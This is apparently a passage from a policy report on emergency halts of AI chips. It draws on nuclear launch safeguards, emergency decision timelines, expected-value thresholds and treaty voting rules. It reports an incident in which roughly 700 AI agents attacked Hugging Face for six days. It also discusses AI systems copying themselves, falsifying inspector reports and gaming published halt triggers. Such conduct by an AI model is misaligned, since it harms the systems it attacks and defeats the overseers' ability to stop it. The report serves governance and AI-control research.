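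Launch crews check an order by matching the codes in the launch message. Those codes come from the Pentagon and other command centres, which hold them at all times, so a match proves only that a command centre sent the message. The crews assume that the president ordered it. Similarly, a chip checking a signature could confirm that a halt order was signed with the right key, but not that the right person had authorised it.

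Blair discusses a proposal by Betts and Waxman to narrow this gap for a first strike. The defense secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. A halt could use similar checks, with one official confirming who gave the order and another that the law allowed it. Neither would judge how serious the emergency was, so someone else would have to.

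### Locks on the weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps people from arming or launching a nuclear weapon until they enter the right code. In National Security Action Memorandum 160, dated 6 June 1962, President Kennedy committed the government to buying these locks. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) covers all the weapons that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive. Inspectors had seen allied aircraft waiting on runways with American bombs on board and a single young American sentry on guard.

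The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, defines these locks by the code alone, while *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes them as requiring several authorised people. A lock that checks only a code will open for one person who knows all of it, so it resembles a single signing key more than a quorum. However, some early versions let two people each know half the combination, and the two-person rule applies to anyone with access to a weapon.

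Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock. Without the limit on wrong codes, someone entering one six-digit code a second could try all one million in less than 12 days.

A digital signature needs no such limit, because nobody could guess one by trial and error. Adding a limit to a halt circuit could be dangerous. If a chip under halt by order ignored all messages after ten bad signatures, its owner could send ten bad signatures so that the chip would ignore a real halt order. If it shut down instead, anyone able to send it messages could turn it off.

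An unlock code also keeps working after its first use. Blair and colleagues describe a president who orders a small strike while leaving the White House by helicopter. Fearing a loss of contact, he might also release codes for further strikes, or even a universal code for every weapon. Crews could then launch more missiles without his approval until someone changed the codes. Changing the codes at missile bases often takes a full day. Airmen have to visit the launch sites, which can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

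Petrie's licences avoid this problem because each works once, on one chip. But the keyholders could recreate the problem if they handed an official their operational key to save time during an emergency. They should sign a narrow order instead, even if they expect to sign another an hour later.

### The dispute over the eight zeros

Kennedy's order for NATO did not cover the Minuteman, a land-based missile that the United States has kept in underground silos since 1962. In August 1963 officials put off deciding whether to add links to it until they had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The launch centres later had a panel with eight code switches, but Blair claimed that until 1977 the correct setting was 00000000 and that every crew knew it.

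Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Air Force told Congress it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual instructed crews to leave the switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. By March 1978, the checklist required crews to insert an unlock code before enabling the missiles.

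Blair's best evidence is the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977. The command wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty, and to do that safely it planned to remove the "launch enable code" from the launch centres and send a code with the launch order instead. The Air Force's own history therefore supports Blair on the more important point, that the crews already had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. The Air Force's denial might still be defensible if it regarded the zeros as a resting position and not a code.

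Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied these locks, thinks the resistance to them was partly political. In *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025), he writes that senior generals distrusted Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. Another participant in the same discussion gave a simpler reason, that the military cared most about being able to launch. Bellovin says Blair's warnings to Congress led to the introduction of real codes, while the official history attributes it to the plan to let crews sleep.

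The operators of a halt system might have similar reasons to weaken it. Under halt by lapse, a company afraid of missing a renewal could press for an emergency licence that never expired, and staff could leave that licence on a server. An auditor who only checked that chips run with valid licences would miss this. The auditor should also withhold a licence from a test chip and check whether the chip stops.

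### How the launch centres vote

Five two-person crews, each in its own launch centre, control a squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles. A crew votes to launch when both members turn their keys at the same time, and a launch requires votes from two crews. An airborne command centre can supply the second vote, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*.

The Park Service says one person could not turn both keys, because the switches were 12 feet apart. Bellovin has read that launch officers worked out how one person could turn both with a spoon and a piece of string. The second crew's vote is a more convincing safeguard, because that crew is in another launch centre, where this trick would not work.

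A centre can also try to block an authorised launch, but Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, that several centres together can override it. A launch therefore needs two of the five centres, and a single dissenter cannot veto it. If each centre independently had a 0.8 probability of surviving an attack, at least two would survive 99.3% of the time.

Accounts of the Cold War system also describe a timer in case only one centre survived. A single vote would start a countdown, and the missiles would launch when it ended unless another centre sent an inhibit command. Wiese quotes an officer as saying that one crew can't launch by itself, so the arrangement may have changed, or the officer may have meant a situation where other centres can still block the launch.

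An emergency halt of AI chips could use a similar timer. Any one of seven keyholders could sign an order that would take effect after an hour unless another keyholder objected. If a second keyholder signed, the order would take effect immediately, even if one keyholder had objected. The timer would help if an attack on communications had cut off the other six keyholders, because their silence would count as consent.

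A thief would need only one share to start the countdown, and in the earlier seven-keyholder example he had a 30% chance of stealing one. But if each of the other six keyholders independently had a 0.8 probability of being reachable within the hour, the chance that none could object would be about 1 in 16,000. The halt could still take effect if the thief also cut their communications, or if a chip received the order but not the objection, so a halt started with a single share should be short.

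### Always and never

People who work on nuclear weapons speak of the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), treats this as a dilemma, because measures that serve one half of the rule tend to weaken the other. Requiring another code or person makes an unauthorised launch harder but gives an authorised one another way to fail, so leaving the switches at zero favoured the "always" half of the rule.

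For a halt, the rule would be that the chips always stop when the rightful keyholders decide they should, and never stop otherwise. If messages fail to arrive, chips under halt by order keep running, which may break the "always" part of the rule, while chips under halt by lapse stop, which may break the "never" part. The lock on a nuclear weapon works like halt by lapse, since neither the weapon nor the chips work without permission. But a launch order resembles a halt order, because someone has to get an urgent message through while an enemy tries to block it.

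The Department of Defense requires that, in normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. If each of a million chips met that standard for accidental halts, the chance that any of them ever stopped by mistake would be about one in a thousand. That is stricter than individual chips need, because data centres already cope with broken accelerators. An error that stopped every chip at once would be far worse, so the strictest standards should apply to what the chips share, such as the signing key and the circuit design.

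### Where the comparison fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews critics' objection that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. This matters for a halt because the chips that run a dangerous system may also serve a hospital, whereas commanders can keep nuclear weapons locked for decades without disrupting civilian services.

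A halt is also largely reversible, unlike a missile launch. Keyholders can restart the chips, even if they can't undo every harm the halt caused. The United States received several false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War, and critics of rapid launch argue that acting on one could have started a nuclear war. A mistaken 12-hour halt would do far less harm, so keyholders should need less evidence to order one.

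Nuclear weapons also differ from AI chips in who owns them. The US government owns its weapons, and their crews are under military discipline. Accelerators belong mostly to private companies in many countries, and an owner may want to defeat a halt. The locks on US weapons in NATO countries are the best nuclear parallel, because their designers also had to plan for an uncooperative person holding the device. But the United States still owned those weapons and could take them home.

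A foreign chip owner would have little reason to accept the American model, in which the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that practically every nuclear-armed state concentrates this power in one person. Even in the United States, 61% of respondents in a poll cited by Knight-Boyle were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

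Delay helps the adversary in both cases. A president who waits may lose missiles and the means of commanding the rest, and keyholders who wait may give an AI system time to copy itself. In the nuclear case, though, officers can calculate when incoming missiles will land. At a 2017 hearing quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, General Paul Selva said that the criteria for launching on warning were basically "driven by physics". Nobody can calculate how long keyholders would have in an AI emergency, so they would find it hard to tell a real deadline from one invented to deceive them.

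Blair calls the pressure on a president to approve retaliation quickly "jamming". His remedy is to rely on submarines, which can survive an attack and wait for orders. A short, renewable halt could similarly give keyholders more time.

### Delegation in advance

A system that depends on one leader needs a plan for losing that leader. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. Blair writes that the United States cut back this authority at the end of the Cold War because it could compromise civilian control.

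Each new British prime minister writes identical "letters of last resort" to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and each letter stays in a safe on board. A commander would open it only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the government. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, and leaving the choice to the commander. A commander could carry out an order to retaliate because British crews can launch without a code from London. Similarly, a letter authorizing someone to halt chips would be useless unless that person also had a key or a sealed order.

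The Soviet Union built a more automatic system called Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. By most accounts, if sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command was lost, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

| System | What sets it off | Who makes the last decision | How it could go wrong |
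|---|---|---|---|
| **British letters** | A commander concludes that the government is gone | The prime minister in advance, or the commander | The commander mistakes a communications failure for an attack. |
| **Perimeter** | Lost contact and signs of nuclear explosions, once leaders have switched it on | A small crew in a bunker | The crew trusts faulty sensors. |
| **Halt by lapse** | No valid renewal arrives | Nobody | A network failure or sabotage stops the chips. |

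Like the other two, halt by lapse has the advantage that an attacker can't prevent the response by killing the decision-makers or cutting their communications.

But halt by lapse is cruder than Perimeter, since silence alone triggers the halt. That would be reckless for missiles but is tolerable for chips, as long as someone can renew the licences afterwards. Designers could require a second condition before the chips stopped, such as a report from an inspector at the data centre. This would prevent some needless halts, but it would also give an AI system something to falsify.

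The keyholders would still need successors, because a disaster that left too few of them alive for a quorum could have the same effect as losing the key.

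## Reaching a decision and a signature within hours

Prepared plans and a permanent staff help American presidents order a nuclear launch within minutes. No government has a similar routine for halting AI chips, so estimates of how long a halt would take have to rely on figures from other emergencies and on assumptions.

The time to signature runs from the first credible alarm to a valid signed halt order. In that time, someone has to confirm that the danger is real, reach the keyholders, decide what to stop, and collect the signatures. A full timeline also includes the time before anyone raises the alarm and the time the order takes to reach the chips.

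### A timeline in minutes

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives target times for the first two stages. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

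OpenAI announced this system after responding much more slowly in July, when about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week later. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

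The timeline below is for a halt by order. Any three of the seven keyholders can order a short halt in the best case, but five must sign in the bad case.

| Stage | Best case (minutes) | Basis | Bad case (minutes) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 30 | OpenAI's target | 10,080 | The week OpenAI took to learn of the Hugging Face breach |
| **Confirmation** | 30 | OpenAI's limit for ruling out a false alarm | 1,440 | Assumption: an outsider needs a day to persuade the developer |
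| **Convening** | 15 | Quorum formula below | 137 | The same formula, with slow replies and two keyholders unreachable |
| **Decision** | 10 | Assumption: about as long as a president might have | 2,880 | Assumption: two days, roughly the gap between a theft and a freeze at Arbitrum (below) |
| **Signing** | 5 | Assumption: everyone has a signing device at hand | 1,080 | GlobalSign's 18-hour day to visit one key site |
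| **Delivery** | 1 | Assumption: the chips are online | 720 | Assumption: staff must travel to a disconnected data centre |
| **Total** | 91 | | 16,337 | |

The time to signature is one hour in the best case and nearly four days in the bad case, not counting the alarm and delivery. A jammed safe like IANA's could add another three days.

In the bad case, the alarm takes longer than all the other stages combined. An attack lasting six days would be over before anyone called a keyholder, so faster signing would not help. In the best case, confirmation takes half the hour. The coordinator could save 15 minutes by calling the keyholders as soon as the alarm arrives, while staff are still checking it. But most of those calls would be unnecessary, so keyholders might start answering more slowly.

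### Waiting for the keyholders

Suppose each of *n* keyholders takes an average of *m* minutes to respond, independently of the others, and that the response times follow an exponential distribution. This means that a keyholder who has not answered yet is as likely to answer in the next minute as at the start. The average wait for the *t*-th response is

*m* × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *t* + 1)).

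If seven keyholders each take an average of 30 minutes to respond, the first response comes after 30/7 minutes, or a little over four. With six keyholders left, the second takes another 30/6 minutes, and so on. The third response arrives after about 15 minutes, the fifth after 33 and the seventh after 78. Waiting for the last keyholder accounts for 30 of those 78 minutes.

These are averages, and a quorum of five would still be incomplete after an hour about 6% of the time. The earlier examples gave each keyholder a 0.8 probability of being reachable within an hour, which corresponds to a slower average response of 37 minutes. At that rate, the fifth response takes about 41 minutes on average.

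If two of the seven keyholders can't respond, all five others must respond to make a quorum, and the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 68.5. If those five take an hour each on average, perhaps because it is the middle of the night, the average wait is 137 minutes, as the table shows.

Under halt by lapse, renewing a licence takes five of seven signatures, so three refusals block it. Those refusals arrive after about 15 minutes, but chips keep running until their current licences expire. With 12-hour licences and evenly spread renewals, that adds six hours for the average chip and 12 for the last one. One-hour licences would cut the longest wait for expiry to an hour but need 12 times as many signatures.

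### How sure to be before halting

Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the loss if a real emergency runs its course, *e* the probability that a halt would avert that loss, and *C* the cost of the halt. Without a halt, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *p*(1 − *e*)*L* + *C*. Halting is therefore worthwhile when

*p* · *e* · *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/(*eL*).

Suppose the halt costs $10 billion, the possible loss is $1 trillion, and the halt has a 50% chance of working. The threshold is then 10/(0.5 × 1,000), or 2%. The table changes one input at a time.

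| Change | How likely the alarm must be to be real |
|---|---|
| **None** | 2% |
| **The halt costs $1 billion** | 0.2% |
| **The halt costs $100 billion** | 20% |
| **The possible loss is $100 billion** | 20% |
| **The halt has a 10% chance of working** | 10% |
| **The possible loss is $10 billion** | No probability is high enough |

If every alarm were exactly 2% likely to be real, halting each time would break even on average, although 49 halts out of 50 would be needless. Fifty halts would cost $500 billion, which is also what the one justified halt would save on average. This calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on trust. After several needless halts, owners would look for ways to disable the circuit, and politicians might take the power away. A decider should count that loss of trust as part of *C*.

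Even so, the chance that an unchecked alarm is real may be below 2%. Suppose a real emergency happens once in ten years, the monitors catch it nine times out of ten, and they also raise ten false alarms a year. Fewer than 1% of alarms are then real. If a quick check eliminates nine out of ten false alarms without dismissing any real ones, about 8% of the remaining alarms are real, and a halt becomes worthwhile.

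The keyholders could also wait for better evidence. Suppose an hour's investigation would settle whether the alarm is real, but the delay would reduce the halt's chance of working from *e* to *e*′. Halting immediately gains *peL* − *C* on average. Waiting gains *p*(*e*′*L* − *C*), because the keyholders incur *C* only if the alarm is real. If the delay reduces the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.4, they should wait when *p* is between 2% and about 9%, and halt immediately above that. If the delay reduces the chance to 0.1, they should halt immediately when *p* is above about 2.4%.

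The calculation also shows why a company might never halt its own chips. If it paid the whole $10 billion but suffered only 1% of the possible loss, it would not profit from halting even if it were certain the alarm was real. This is another reason to give the decision to someone who answers to the people at risk.

All these inputs are guesses, and if the estimate of *L* is ten times too high, the threshold is ten times too low. Keyholders will not produce better estimates during an emergency call, so the formula is more useful for setting rules in advance, particularly for deciding how much more evidence a worldwide halt should require than a halt of one building.

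Customers can reduce the harm from a halt by preparing for one. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because it could disrupt their daily work. If hospitals had already tested their backups, officials could reasonably order a halt on weaker evidence.

### How quickly people have decided in past emergencies

On 11 September 2001 the second hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center at 9:03 a.m. By about 9:25 the Federal Aviation Administration's command centre had stopped take-offs nationwide. About 20 minutes later, after a plane struck the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, on his first day as the centre's operations manager, ordered all aircraft to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 aircraft landed without incident, and the 9/11 Commission later called the order unprecedented.

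Sliney could act quickly because he did not have to assemble a committee and controllers were already in contact with the planes. A halt system could copy both advantages. It may not have his third, which was evidence that anyone could see on television, because the first signs of an AI emergency might be a few odd lines in a log.

Stock exchanges are faster still because nobody has to decide to halt trading. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. On 9 March 2020 the index reached the 7% limit about four minutes after the market opened.

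China's experience shows the risk of badly chosen limits. In January 2016 it introduced a similar rule, with limits of 5% and 7%, that ended trading early on two of its first four days. Investors may have rushed to sell before the rule closed the market. Regulators then suspended the rule.

An automatic halt of AI chips would need a trigger as easy to measure as a share price. Inside one company, a detected breach of a security boundary might be good enough, and Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. A worldwide halt is a poor candidate for automation because an attacker who could fake the trigger could stop every chip.

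Arbitrum's security council shows that a group can take days to act even when the facts are fairly clear. Thieves robbed the cryptocurrency service KelpDAO on 18 April 2026, and the council froze some of the money on 20 April, according to *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* (Miller, 2026). The council's own notice gives the next day's date, but The Block had reported the freeze by 12:26 that morning. One council member, Griff Green, described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political" in a post quoted by MetaTrader's *Arbitrum Acts Fast*. The council also consulted law enforcement before acting.

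The freeze caught about a quarter of the $292 million stolen. Delay does not account for all the rest, because the theft involved other networks that the council did not control. In May the same council took about 66 hours to fix a flaw in Arbitrum's governance software, from the first notification to the completed change, according to Arbitrum. No money was at risk, so there was less reason to hurry. Keyholders who have to argue about principles as well as facts could therefore plausibly take two days to decide in a bad case.

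### What makes a fast decision legitimate

The order against Anthropic in June 2026 was fast. The company received it at 5:21 p.m., and Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* gives the reported deadline as 90 minutes. Within hours, Anthropic's website showed one of the models as unavailable, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. A warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly helped to prompt the order, according to Nolan (2026) in *A warning from Amazon led the White House*.

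Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein similarly argued that the United States had enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent framework for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls 18 days later, according to an Anthropic notice that Willison (2026) quotes.

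The objections Lisa Klaassen and Frazier raised in October concern who decides on a halt, what it stops and when it is justified. A government can answer the first two in advance, but the third is harder.

The law should name one office to decide and list its deputies in order of succession. The decider can consult others but should not need their agreement, because that would mean convening a second group. The keyholders would then check that the halt order came from that office and was within its powers.

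An official who can only choose between doing nothing and stopping everything will probably wait too long. Gruetzemacher (2026) grades containment by severity, from isolating one target to shutdowns across several countries. Lieu describes his AI Kill Switch Act similarly, with restrictions first and a shutdown only as a last resort. He writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Keyholders could prepare message templates for each grade, then fill in only which chips to stop and for how long when an emergency occurs. But the official must be able to skip grades, because trying each milder measure first could give a dangerous system time to spread.

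**When a halt is justified.** *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response when people lose control of an AI system. It also found that AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. Detection relied mainly on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking.

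*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, sets out seven indicators and five warning levels that could serve as a starting point. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. These levels are better for deciding when to put keyholders on standby than when to order a halt, since an isolated incident may be harmless.

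A halt needs a more specific trigger. For example, the rule could permit a 12-hour halt when two independent sources confirm that an AI system is attacking computers outside its operator's control, and the operator has not stopped it within 30 minutes of a warning. Officials and the public could later check whether each condition held. However, if the trigger is published, an AI system, or a person misusing one, could stay just below it or stage a false emergency that meets it. The decider should therefore have some discretion to order a halt outside the published triggers, but that halt should be shorter, and the decider should have to publish the reasons.

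Published triggers only partly answer the third objection. They make the decision predictable and let others check it, but nobody has enough experience of AI emergencies to know whether a given trigger corresponds to a 2% or a 20% chance of disaster.

### Expiry, review and rehearsals

An automatic expiry works only if the halt lasts long enough for a wider group to consider extending it. In the bad-case timeline, convening five keyholders, deciding and signing take about 68 hours, so a 12-hour halt would end long before they could extend it. One solution is to let the original three keyholders renew the halt up to five times, for a maximum of 72 hours in total, publishing a reason each time. After that, only the wider group could keep the chips stopped. The June order against Anthropic would have needed at least five more extensions if each had lasted three days.

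The wider group should review the evidence from the beginning and include people who took no part in the first decision. Otherwise it may extend a mistaken halt just to avoid embarrassing those who ordered it.

A review afterwards is meant to establish whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, and to publish how long each stage took. One commenter on Arbitrum's April notice asked for a full timeline from the discovery of the theft to the freeze. A review is no substitute for expiry, especially because the appeal periods in Lieu's bill run for days or weeks.

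Reviewers should also examine decisions not to halt. If only halts lead to an inquiry, a nervous keyholder can avoid trouble by always refusing. The company or agency under review should not set the limits of the inquiry. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack. They produced 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune reports.

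Somani and colleagues recommend that developers adopt clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly. They also want governments to consider mandatory incident reports and to protect employees who raise concerns. These measures could shorten the alarm stage if a company's managers were slow to act. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

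RAND also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI crisis. A halt drill should continue beyond the decision until a test chip stops. It should also record how many minutes each stage takes, so that measurements can replace the assumptions in the timeline.

Some drills should present a false alarm or an order outside the decider's powers, and the keyholders should pass only if they refuse to sign. People who have only practised signing may find it hard to refuse during a real emergency. Other drills could briefly halt a small group of chips in use, with the owners' consent, to find out which hospitals and other essential services depend on them.

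## Decision rules for an international body

A national law can name one official to order a halt. Governments are unlikely to give one foreigner that power over their chips, so an international body would need a voting rule that worked even when its strongest members disagreed. Existing treaties offer three types of rule, which differ mainly in what happens if the members do nothing:

- **Approval needed:** nothing happens until enough members vote yes.
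- **Approval presumed:** the action goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.
- **Act first:** one official decides, and others review the decision afterwards.

### How existing treaties handle urgent decisions

| Body | What it can decide | Votes | Time allowed | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UN Security Council** | Binding sanctions or military force | Nine of 15, with no permanent member against | No deadline | Approval needed |
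| **Nuclear test-ban treaty's council** | An inspection of a suspected test site | 30 of 51 | 96 hours | Approval needed |
| **International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) board** | A finding that a state has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement | A majority of those voting, from 35 members | No deadline | Approval needed |
| **Chemical weapons council** | Stopping an inspection that a member has requested | Three-quarters of all members | 12 hours | Approval presumed |
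| **World Health Organization (WHO)** | Declaring an international health emergency | None; the director-general decides after taking advice | No overall deadline | Act first |

The Security Council can act quickly if nobody uses a veto. In June 1950 it called on North Korea to withdraw from the South about a day after the invasion began, but it could do so only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, so nobody has tried to meet its 96-hour deadline for deciding on an inspection request in a real case.

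The chemical weapons rule is the most unusual because an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. The council can stop it only if at least 31 of its 41 members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote, and the council's discussions must not delay the inspectors. For most matters of substance, the council needs a two-thirds majority to act, according to *Executive Council*, a page by the OPCW, the organisation that runs the convention.

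The council later reviews whether the accusing state abused the procedure, and can consider making that state pay some of the costs. No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Under the rule, a government does not need to win a vote to get an inspection, but it still has to be willing to accuse another government openly.

The WHO only partly fits the third type, because its director-general consults an emergency committee before acting. The committee was divided over COVID-19 when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare an emergency until 30 January. In July 2022 he declared one for mpox although most committee members opposed it. An official who can act alone can decide quickly, but may still prefer to wait for agreement.

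Governments have mostly let international bodies make decisions easily when the consequences are mild. The WHO's emergency declaration allows only non-binding recommendations, and a chemical weapons challenge inspection lets outsiders look at a site but not close it. The Security Council can order sanctions or war, and five countries kept a veto over its decisions. Stopping another country's chips is more intrusive than inspecting them, so governments would probably demand a stricter voting rule than the one for chemical weapons inspections, unless the halt was very short.

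### One alarm and six hours to act

Suppose an international body has 15 members. An AI system in a data centre in one major power, the host, is attacking computers abroad. A rival power asks for a 12-hour halt of the chips in that data centre, but the host insists that its engineers have the system under control. After six hours the system will probably have copied itself too widely for a halt to work.

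If the host has a veto, there will be no halt, however good the evidence. Suppose instead that nobody has a veto, the host cannot vote, and a halt needs nine votes. The rival must then find eight more votes among the other 13 members. Even if all 13 governments support the halt, the vote will succeed only 29% of the time if each has a 50% chance of sending its delegate instructions in time.

If approval is presumed, those late replies count as consent. With the chemical weapons proportions, 12 of the 13 neutral members would have to object to block a halt, so a halt they all supported would certainly go ahead. But if the alarm was false and all 13 opposed the halt, enough of their objections would arrive in time to stop it only about once in 600 attempts, given the same slow communications. Letting a simple majority of the 13 block the halt would raise their chance of stopping it to 50%.

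| Rule | Chance of a halt if all 13 neutral members want it | Chance of a halt if all 13 oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval needed, with a veto for the host** | 0% | 0% |
| **Approval needed, nine of 15, no vetoes** | 29% | 0% |
| **Approval presumed, 12 must object** | 100% | 99.8% |
| **Approval presumed, seven must object** | 100% | 50% |
| **Act first** | Depends on the official | Depends on the official |

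An official who could act before the two powers agreed might order the halt within minutes, and the powers would then argue about it while the chips were off. But the host could concentrate all its pressure on that official, who might also need the host's support to be reappointed.

For a short halt, the best of these rules seems to be the one that treats the halt as approved unless a simple majority votes to block it. It doesn't depend on one person's nerve, and it gives the neutral members a realistic chance of stopping an abuse. The 12-hour deadline in the chemical weapons rule would have to shrink to an hour or two, so each government would need a delegate on call with authority to vote.

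The body also needs a rule for what happens when the 12 hours are up. If both powers must agree to extend the halt, the host can end it by refusing. If both must agree to lift it, the rival can keep the host's chips off indefinitely. It would be safer to let the halt expire unless a majority of the neutral members voted to extend it.

### When the vote and the keys are separate

Because a chip checks only signatures, whoever can block them has a veto, whatever the treaty's voting rule is.

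Suppose the body decides by majority, but a halt order needs signatures from five of seven keyholders, three of them in the United States, two in China and two elsewhere. The US government has no veto in the vote, but it can prevent any halt by forbidding its three keyholders to sign. China cannot do this with only two. If the treaty gave China a formal veto, China could block a halt at the vote and the United States could block it at the signing. The reverse problem is that the three American keyholders and any two others could halt the chips without a vote.

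Under halt by lapse, the same three American keyholders could stop every chip by refusing to renew the licences, even if the body had voted to keep the chips running. Negotiators should therefore check the distribution of keys as carefully as the voting rule.

Another solution is to make each vote a signature. Each of the 15 members' delegates would hold a key, and the chip would stop on receiving nine valid signatures. No separate keyholders could then refuse to carry out the decision. This works well when members must approve a halt. If approval is presumed unless enough members object, however, the chip can't distinguish a government's consent from an objection that someone blocked. Somebody would have to certify that the deadline had passed without enough objections, and that person could obstruct the halt by refusing.

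If the body keeps separate keyholders, the treaty should limit them to checking that the vote took place and that the order matches it. If some refuse to sign because they disagree with the vote, deputies in other countries could sign instead, provided their keys count toward the quorum. Replacing the keyholders who refuse would probably take too long.

If no quorum will sign, the body can only ask governments to cut the power to their own data centres, and they may refuse. The IAEA faced a similar refusal in 1993, when it demanded access to two sites where it suspected North Korea of hiding nuclear waste. North Korea denied access and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the matter to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to reconsider, but the inspectors still did not get the access.

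### What the draft agreements say about emergencies

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty. The treaty would ban the largest AI training runs and require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility.

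An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would initially have two members, the United States and China, and could take new action only if both agreed. A technical body below the council, led by a director-general, would run the monitoring. Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

| Emergency power | Who could use it | How the US or China could block it |
|---|---|---|
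| **Tighten the limits on training or on unmonitored chips** | The director-general alone, for 30 days | By refusing to extend the change, and perhaps by an earlier veto |
| **Pause a training run** | The technical body | By veto |
| **Disable chips remotely** | The Executive Council | By withholding agreement |
| **Inspect a suspected site** | The Executive Council, with access due within 24 hours | By withholding agreement |
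| **Sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware** | Any member state with credible evidence | No formal way to block it beforehand |

The director-general's 30-day power is a clear example of acting first and reviewing afterwards. The draft gives the United States and China each a general veto over the technical body, but also provides that urgent changes "remain in effect for thirty days". It does not specify whether either country could veto an urgent change during that period. Negotiators would need to decide, because an immediate veto would defeat the purpose of letting the director-general act alone.

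The power to disable chips is the closest thing in the draft to a shared halt. Scher and colleagues list it as one possible way to verify chip use, for cases where inspectors can't confirm that owners are following the rules. They don't say who would hold the signing keys. If the host in the six-hour example were the United States or China, it could block a remote halt of its own chips, because the council acts by consensus.

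Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, an accused state has no vote, and an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. In their draft, both council members must approve each inspection, so either could refuse one on its own territory. Their dispute procedure would also be too slow for the example, because it gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it.

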